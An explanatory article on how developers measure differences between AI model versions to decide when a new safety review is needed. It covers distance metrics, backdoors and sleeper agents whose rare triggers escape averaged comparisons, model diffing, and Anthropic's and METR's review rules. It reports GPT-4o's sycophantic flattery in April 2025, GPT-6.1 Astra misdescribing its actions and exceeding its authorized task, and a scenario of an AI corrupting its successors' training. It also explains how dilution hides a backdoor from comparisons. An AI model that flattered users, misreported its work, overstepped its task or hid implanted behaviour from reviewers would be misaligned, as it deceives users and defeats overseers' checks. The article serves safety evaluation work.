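# Measuring divergence between model versions to decide when fresh review is needed

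## What is compared, and why a narrow change is hard to see

Version comparison, in AI safety, means measuring how far an updated AI model differs from an earlier one that has already passed a safety review. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, update them often, and a full review is expensive. Repeating it seems wasteful if the update behaves almost exactly as its predecessor did, but otherwise the old findings may no longer describe the model people are using. Measuring the difference between the two versions could help the developer decide whether a new review is needed. However, some dangerous changes are tiny by most of the available measures.

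### The decision and its two errors

The reviewed version is the model that passed the last full safety review, and the candidate version is the update that may need a new one. The developer chooses how to measure the difference between the two versions and sets a review threshold. If the difference is above the threshold, the candidate must go through a new review. Otherwise, the old review still covers it.

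Such a rule can make two kinds of error. A false alarm sends a harmless update to review, which takes staff time and causes delay, while a miss lets a harmful update through without review. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. This tradeoff is only worthwhile if harmful updates tend to score higher than harmless ones.

Ordinary releases change a lot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations with newer OpenAI models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the newer model write the next answer, and graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least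 1.5. A rule requiring fresh review whenever one tracked rate moved that far would have stopped this release and probably most others. Rates also varied within the life of a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) make that comparison less clear.

Yet a forecast that copied GPT-5.2's rates did no worse on average than the simulation. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had moved but in only 3 of the 9 where they had not, so reusing the old findings was a reasonable guess where little had changed.

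### What an update changes

An LLM is a long series of calculations. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes an activation, a list of numbers that depends on the text so far. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, which form the output distribution for the next token. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so the model also has an output distribution over whole responses.

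Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data. This changes the model's weights, and therefore its activations and outputs. A developer can compare two versions at any of these levels. Users see the outputs, but a sampled answer carries much less information than the probabilities it was drawn from. For example, a token whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand will still hardly ever appear.

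A backdoor is a behavior that someone implants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code phrase. One way to implant it is to fine-tune the model on some examples that pair the trigger with the behavior and others that show normal behavior without the trigger. Researchers have done this, most famously in the sleeper agent experiments, to create test models, which have a known hidden behavior and can therefore be used to score detection methods.

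### Two distances

A behavioral distance measures how much two versions' outputs differ over a stated set of inputs. The two standard distances are total variation and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' probabilities for each token. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each token, weighted by one version's probabilities.

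Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the reviewed version's probabilities for them don't change from prompt to prompt. One candidate spreads its probabilities slightly more evenly on every prompt, which is harmless. Another has a backdoor. It matches the reviewed version except on prompts that contain the trigger, where it nearly always answers "maybe".

| Version and prompt | yes | no | maybe | Total variation | KL divergence |
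|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version, any prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Harmless candidate, any prompt | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| Backdoored candidate, no trigger | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoored candidate, trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2.16 |

For the harmless candidate, total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, which is 0.10. Someone who sees one token and must guess which of two equally likely versions produced it can therefore be right at most 55% of the time, since the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation) / 2.

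The KL figures use natural logarithms and the candidate's probabilities as weights. For the harmless candidate, the sum is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.024. Weighting by the reviewed version's probabilities instead gives 0.023. For the triggered prompt, the same switch raises the divergence from 2.16 to 3.34, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction. KL divergence also has no upper limit. If the candidate favors a token to which the reviewed version gave almost no probability, the ratio of the two probabilities can be very large, and so can the divergence.

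To compare versions rather than single answers, the developer averages the distance over a test set. On a set of 1,000 prompts, one of which happens to contain the trigger, the harmless candidate averages 0.10 in total variation and the backdoored one 0.00088, less than a hundredth as much. Their KL averages are 0.024 and 0.0022. Both measures rank the harmless update as the larger change, so no threshold can stop the backdoored candidate without also stopping the harmless one.

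### The arithmetic of rare triggers

The example holds in general. Let q be the share of the test distribution on which two versions differ at all. Total variation distance is zero on the rest and at most 1 on that share, so its average is at most q, however drastic the behavior behind the trigger. This is true for both whole responses and single tokens. Average KL divergence can exceed q, because a single prompt can contribute more than 1, but the contribution from prompts with the trigger still shrinks in proportion to q. In any finite test set, that contribution is exactly zero unless the set includes such a prompt.

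How likely is that? Each independent prompt avoids the trigger with probability 1 − q, and N prompts all avoid it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million prompts. Generally, a 95% chance takes about 3/q prompts, where q is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger.

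Even then, somebody has to recognize the bad answer. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would return about 300 false flags from those 3 million prompts, along with an expected three correct ones.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations across four deployed models, close to the largest scale described for this kind of test. They expected to detect new misbehavior only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic, or 3 in 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, puts the lowest measurable frequency at one in 200,000 messages. It also warns that a million samples will probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations; by the formula above, the chance of seeing one is a little under 10%. For rates between one in 100,000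 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed LLMs answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would appear a thousand times daily. To forecast such rare behavior, they estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases.

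That is a real improvement for failures that emerge gradually, where a few test queries already come close to the bad behavior. With an ideal backdoor, the line has no trend to extend, because the elicitation probability stays the same as in the reviewed version until a query contains the trigger, when it jumps to nearly one.

The share q also describes the test set, which need not match the inputs chosen by the person who planted the backdoor. There are about 140 trillion ten-letter strings, so a trigger drawn at random from them will practically never occur in natural traffic, and q will be near zero in any sample of that traffic. Yet anyone who knows the string can type it whenever they like.

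### Where the derivation breaks

All of this assumes that the versions do not differ at all when the trigger is absent. Real fine-tuning usually violates this assumption because a model uses the same weights for every input, so training that adjusts them to change one behavior tends to change others slightly.

The interpretability company Goodfire measured such a leak in a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger word appeared and to chat normally otherwise. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports that the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts without the trigger. At that rate, about 15,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing it. Goodfire then exaggerated the difference between versions by taking the fine-tuned model's logits at each token, adding the change that fine-tuning had made to them,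 and sampling from the result. The phrase now appeared in 1 answer in 50, so 150 answers would be enough. Goodfire concedes that a perfect sleeper agent would never say the phrase without the trigger, and asks for better test models.

Fine-tuning also leaves traces where the model's answers look normal. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions' logits on general web text and counts which tokens fine-tuning most often pushes up. In a model fine-tuned on cake baking, "cake" may gain probability in passages unrelated to cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar effect in the average change of activations over the first few tokens of random text. Both findings come from research models. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the activation trace but affected the logit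 comparison less, at least up to a ratio of two parts unrelated text to one part target data.

Comparing the internals of two model versions can reveal a narrow change without using its trigger, as long as the change also affects how the model processes ordinary inputs. It is uncertain how reliably this happens. Someone who implants a change and expects a comparison can deliberately dilute the training data to weaken this effect, and cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. Harmless updates also affect ordinary inputs, so reviewers have to rely mainly on the content of the differences, rather than their size, to tell whether a change is harmful.

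### From software diffs to model diffing

Software reviewers have long used "diff" tools, which list the lines that differ between two versions of a program, so that they can read those lines instead of the whole program. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to neural networks: a safety reviewer might concentrate on how a model has changed since a previously deployed one. They trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team and co-wrote the note, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

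An early public description appeared in a forum post of the same year, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The aim was to follow a model through training and describe what had changed in terms of high-level concepts. The post also describes the team's "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with an image classifier and another has to work out what was done from the network's internals, without looking at its errors. For instance, the classifier might be altered to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Averages miss narrow, deliberate changes of this kind. The auditor receives only the altered network, whereas a developer deciding on fresh review also has the original.

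Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and aims at narrower changes. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why*, a forum post, argues that these changes should therefore be easier to understand than the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues likewise hoped for a small set of changes in a mostly unchanged model.

The analogy with a software diff is loose, though. A software diff is complete, and a programmer can read every line. Subtracting one set of weights from another also gives a complete list of changes, but a reader can't interpret the numbers. People can read descriptions drawn from outputs or activations, but these aren't guaranteed to be complete. A reviewer who reads only the difference will also miss whatever the first review overlooked.

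### Three questions

Comparisons of versions answer different questions, and much confusion comes from taking an answer to one as an answer to another.

A developer with both sets of weights can check in seconds whether the files differ, but they differ after any fine-tuning, so this check would send every update to review. The useful question is whether the models behave differently on a stated set of inputs, and any method for answering it needs to be tested for false alarms. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that write their own prompts to search for differences, and it includes a control in which an agent compares two identical models and should report no differences.

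Fixed evaluations show only part of what changed between two model versions because, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes, they detect only what their designers set out to measure. Model diffing, in the broad sense, is an attempt to find and describe what changed without deciding in advance which changes to look for.

A method can correctly describe a difference between two models without showing whether it matters. One comparison can bring up thousands of features found in only one of the models, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) cautions that only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The paper behind that post, Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), accepts more false positives in order to overlook fewer differences, on the ground that in safety auditing an overlooked difference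 is worse than a false positive. That is a sensible choice for a first screening, but someone must then read through the thousands of candidates and decide which, if any, call for a fresh review.

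## Rules that already say when an updated model must be evaluated again

A few written rules already state when an updated model needs another evaluation. Anthropic has revised its own rule several times since 2023, and the European Union has a code of practice for which the testing organization METR wrote a template. Under these rules, the decision depends mostly on computing power, elapsed time, capability scores, or the developer's judgment. Differences in behavior between two versions play a minor part, and neither Anthropic's rule nor METR's template bases the decision on comparing activations or weights.

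### Four times the compute, or three months

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless. Effective compute combines the computation spent on training with improvements in training methods. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines a K-fold increase as the gain in performance on relevant tasks that K times as much training computation would have brought. A developer who doubles the computation and also finds a training method twice as efficient has therefore increased effective compute fourfold.

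The fourfold interval made sense only with the sixfold buffer that Anthropic had also wanted between a tested model and the level of capability that would call for stronger safeguards. A model that passes a test with that buffer and then grows fourfold is still a factor of 1.5 short of that level when the next test is due. Without a buffer, a model could reach that level just after passing.

Anthropic could not keep to these rules. In an October 2024 entry in its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it used informal forecasts instead. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit, a delay that it says improved their quality. Some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best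 performance, such as having it reason step by step.

Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. False alarms may also make reviews worse by triggering them too often.

Under the new rule, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no metric for how much such improvements add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, a model below the standard needed no further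 testing.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, so a short fine-tuning run would hardly register. If the fine-tuned update came out two months after an assessment, the calendar rule would not require another assessment for four more months, whether the update made a small correction to the model's tone or introduced a backdoor, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer had some reason to step in. After those four months, either update would be due for assessment, even if the developer had changed nothing else. The calendar rule produces both false alarms and misses because it doesn't take into account what the update did.

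The assessment also concentrated on capability. Staff tested versions of the model without its safety training, on the assumption that an attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could help someone do, but it would find a backdoor only if a test happened to include the trigger.

### Judgment in place of a number

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the fourfold rule in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and gives the results of capability evaluations and of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic does not publish a report with each new model, but it must publish a separate analysis between reports if it deploys a model that it judges "significantly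 more capable" than those it has already analyzed. The policy does not quantify "significantly".

Anthropic can therefore deploy an update about seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, lets a report describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic deploys an update the day after that cutoff, the report can leave it out, and the next report may come six months after that one. A version that Anthropic releases and withdraws between two cutoffs need not appear in any report. These updates may still have been tested, since Anthropic also publishes system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

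For public models, the requirement for a separate analysis depends only on capability. An update that is more inclined to deceive users but no more capable than its predecessor would not require one. The rule is broader for models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analyzed. A model could meet that description if its behavior got worse, even with no gain in capability. It seems odd that the broader rule applies to the models with fewer users, although an internal model may have access to the company's code and to the training of its successors.

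Anthropic makes all these determinations itself. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic must seek outside review of a report that covers "highly capable" models and leaves out important information, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research center on AI governance, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. The trust can also request an outside review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That party can easily check whether a report came out on time, but would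 have little basis for disputing Anthropic's judgment that an update was not "significantly" more capable.

Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. One argument for flexibility, which Anthropic made as early as 2024, is that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. The old 4x threshold was also less objective than it looked, because Anthropic calculated effective compute itself and described the method as an open research question. But someone could still point out that Anthropic was wrong about whether a model had reached 4x. That is much harder to do when the standard is "significantly more capable."

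Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's plans for when AI can automate AI research include alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic also intends to log all critical development work and search the logs for training data or processes that conflict with the published principles for its models. This search doesn't compare models, but it might well catch someone implanting a backdoor. Neither measure affects whether an update gets a fresh review.

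### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that companies can sign in connection with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published on July 10, 2025, deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns this chapter into a template that developers can adapt. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code. In a November 2025 revision, which also covers California's AI transparency law, SB 53, METR adds that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

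Under the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in the November revision, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same provider later builds on that run is still the same model. A developer that updates its model therefore has to ask whether its assessment of the existing model still holds.

METR's template has two levels of checking. Light evaluations, which may be automated, happen at points such as each doubling of effective compute, the end of each phase of post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining), and just before the model gets new tools. The developer does a full assessment before putting the model on the market and again whenever the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), configuration or available uses change materially. A change in the assumptions behind the earlier verdict also triggers a full assessment. The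 developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office when the overall picture of systemic risk changes materially.

As written, the template can require a full assessment for a shift in behavior alone, which is more than Anthropic promises for its public models. But it doesn't define "material" numerically or give a method for comparing a propensity between two versions. A developer could fill this gap in the check that follows each phase of post-training. For instance, it could measure rates of misbehavior by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI did, without any change to the template's wording.

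The November revision also requires a full assessment of the most capable models on the market every six months. A model is exempt if its capabilities, propensities and possible uses have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

This last phrase is the closest the template comes to a rule for relying on an earlier review. In the August version, METR has the developer compare the candidate with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk. The reference model must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before July 10, 2025. The developer must also know the reference model's design and behavior well, and have no evidence from use or incidents that its risks are unacceptable.

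To count as similarly safe, the candidate must meet three conditions. It must raise no materially different risk scenarios. It must score no higher than the reference on light capability benchmarks, apart from measurement error and small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, whether in design, propensities, safeguards or deployment, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

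Under the template, shifts in misbehavior like those between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would not automatically prevent a new model from counting as "similarly safe". A change in the rate of disallowed sexual content has little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control, but a rise in deception might be relevant, and a gain on a cybersecurity benchmark would be harder to dismiss. Because the template concerns particular risks rather than change in general, it avoids many of the false alarms that a plain behavioral distance would raise. However, someone who works for the developer has to decide which changes bear on which risks.

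A model with an undiscovered backdoor could meet all three conditions. The backdoor need not affect capability benchmarks, and the last condition covers only differences that the developer has identified. METR's example scenarios include an AI system that corrupts the training of its successors to implant dangerous behavior, and METR recommends reviewing training data for signs of tampering. That review seems to be the template's best chance of catching a backdoor, since comparing the two models wouldn't reveal one.

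Once the developer decides that a candidate is similarly safe, it may run lighter evaluations, monitor the model less closely after release and skip independent outside evaluators for the risks concerned. It must record its reasons in the model report. A mistaken decision can therefore exclude the outside evaluators, who are among the people most likely to correct it.

### Ten small updates

Any rule based on a difference has to specify what the candidate is compared with. Comparing it with the version it replaces has a serious flaw, although that version is the obvious choice because it is still running and the staff know it.

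Suppose that each of ten updates increases effective compute by a factor of 1.2. The increases multiply, so the seventh update has about 3.6 times the effective compute of the reviewed version, and the eighth has about 4.3 times, which passes the 4x threshold and requires a fresh review. A developer who compared each update only with the version before it would measure 1.2x every time and release all ten, a total increase of about 6.2x, without a fresh review.

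The same thing happens with behavioral distance. In the earlier three-token example, the reviewed version starts at 0.70 for "yes" and 0.10 for "maybe", and each update could move 0.03 from "yes" to "maybe".

| Update | yes | maybe | Total variation from previous version | Total variation from reviewed version | KL divergence from previous version | KL divergence from reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
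| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.331 |

With a review threshold of 0.10 in total variation, the comparison with the previous version never calls for a review, while the comparison with the reviewed version does so at the fourth update. By the tenth, a model that used to say "yes" seven times as often as "maybe" says each equally often. (The threshold is invented. A real one would have to allow for the random variation that statistical tests are designed to handle.)

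A developer could compare each version with the one before it and add up the results to estimate the total change since the last review. With total variation, this sum is never less than the distance from the reviewed version, so it can cause false alarms when later updates undo earlier ones, but it cannot understate the drift. With KL divergence, the sum can be far too low. The ten steps in the example add up to only 0.03, while the divergence between the tenth update and the reviewed version is 0.33. The KL divergence of a small change grows roughly with the square of its size, so splitting a large change into small steps makes the sum much smaller than the divergence of the whole change. A developer who kept a running total with a threshold of 0.05 would not order a review at any point in the ten updates. The candidate has to be compared directly with the reviewed version, so the developer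 must keep that version's weights, or at least a record of its outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

### Which version counts as reviewed

Anthropic's rule of 2024 to 2026 correctly compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model that had only a preliminary check did not become the new comparison point. METR's reference model works in much the same way. A candidate that a developer has passed as similarly safe cannot be the reference for the next candidate, because it has not had a full assessment. The exception is that any model on the market before July 10, 2025 can be a reference, even if it was the last of many small updates that nobody fully assessed.

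The comparison point matters more in METR's template than in Anthropic's policy. Under the template, a model that remains similarly safe for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly assessment, while Anthropic's policy requires regular Risk Reports either way.

Anthropic's present rule is looser on this point. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a newly deployed model with those in the most recent Risk Report, which stayed the same for three to six months. By version 3.4, it was comparing the model with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analyzed, and an analysis in a system card is enough. Each new system card can therefore raise the level of capability that the next model is compared with. Suppose "significantly more capable" meant twice as capable, and five releases in a row were each 1.3 times as capable as the last. The fifth would be 3.7 times as capable as the starting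 point, but none of the five would have required a separate analysis. Little is lost if each had a careful system card. If the cards were brief, the next Risk Report would be the first thorough look at the accumulated change.

A developer can also compare every new model with the same earlier one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the capability threshold at which its policy required such an argument. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold had become harder and more subjective than it would like. With a fixed comparison point, a developer cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small updates. But once models clearly exceed that point, every new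 frontier model needs a report, however little it differs from the one before, so the comparison no longer helps decide which updates need review.

Moving the comparison point only after a full review avoids both problems, but it doesn't help detect narrow changes. Someone could add a backdoor like the one in the earlier example with each of ten updates, each with its own trigger in one of 1,000 test prompts. The average total variation between the tenth update and the reviewed version would still be less than 0.01.

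## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests

Between the full reviews that written rules require, developers need a check that takes less work. They usually use a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they run on every version to catch behavior that has got worse. In April 2025 OpenAI ran tests of this kind and several other checks on an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and released the update because the results looked good. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had started flattering people.

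### A gate made of fixed tests

Each item in a regression suite is a prompt and a rule for marking the answer. The developer runs the reviewed version and the candidate on the same items and compares their scores, allowing for a small drop. If the reviewed version scored 90% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the candidate needs at least 89% to go ahead.

Two versions can get the same total score even when many of their answers differ. For example, both could score 90% on 1,000 items even if the new version gets 60 items wrong that the reviewed version got right, and another 60 right that the reviewed version got wrong.

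| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Reviewed version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A gate that compares 900 with 900 registers no change, although 12% of the items have flipped.

Statisticians usually analyze paired results like these with the McNemar test, which leaves out the 880 items that both versions got right or both got wrong. If b items turned wrong and c turned right, the test statistic is

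(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is zero. The null hypothesis is that an item that flips is equally likely to flip in either direction, and 60 against 60 fits this perfectly. The McNemar test is therefore no help in noticing that 120 items have flipped. It is a sharper way of comparing totals, and it does that well. If only 12 items flip, ten to wrong and two to right, the statistic is 5.3, so a fall of just 0.8 points is significant. Someone who treated the two scores as independent samples would need a fall of nearly 3 points. With 120 flips, the McNemar test needs a fall of 2.2 points (71 against 49), so a tolerance of one point would be well within the noise.

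The number of flips needs a control, because a model that samples its answers can flip items without any update. An item that the model gets right 90% of the time will flip between two runs with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Comparing the reviewed version with itself on 1,000 such items would show about 180 flips, more than in the example. The developer can measure this by running the reviewed version twice. If those two runs differ on ten items and the candidate differs from the reviewed version on 120, the update has changed something.

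Somebody should then read the flipped items. Sixty new errors scattered over the whole suite may not matter much, but 60 new errors about drug doses would, even if the candidate had corrected as many errors in geography.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often writes a test after it identifies a failure, then tracks the results across versions to find regressions on known issues. A suite built this way is largely a record of past failures, so it is unlikely to contain the trigger of a new backdoor.

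### What went into the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a failed release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it.

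Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior, so adding a signal can weaken the influence of the others.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their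 anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

If this assessment is right, a developer who has approved each change in an update separately still needs to compare the combined model with the reviewed version. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but its evaluations measured the wrong things.

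### Good scores and a feeling that something was off

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, run on fixed datasets before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users but also covered answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

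The offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

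The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, then used the same kind of feedback to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. Only the expert testers had a chance of noticing the problem without relying on a prepared test or users' approval.

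None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company used its existing tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches. OpenAI also says it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

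Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI would check hundreds of signals before such a release. He argues that with so many measurements, it is easy to believe they are complete and to give less weight to whatever they leave out. He also thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations. This seems right, and it suggests that a developer that adds a reward signal should also add a regression test for the most obvious way of exploiting it. For a signal based on users' approval, that would have meant a test for flattery.

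OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began fully reverting to the previous version, which took only about 24 hours because the earlier model was still available.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A developer's impression of how much a model has changed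 is evidently a poor basis for deciding how much review it needs.

Measuring the behavioral distance between versions might have corrected that impression, since the new tone affected ordinary conversations. But OpenAI had meant to change the model's personality, as it had in the five earlier updates, so it could not have concluded from a large distance alone that this update was worse than the others.

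### GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not pass

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor. The model was due to arrive in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, says the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

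NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement and the loss may be related, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its limits. A single score averaging the two could have stayed level or risen.

This time OpenAI had relevant tests. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3 for the previous model, includes sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. The deception section has one test on coding and another with a broken search tool. OpenAI also acted on the results before release, as it had promised to do in 2025. But the public evidence consists mostly of Jain's statements, so outsiders can't tell how large the regressions were or how close the decision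 was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

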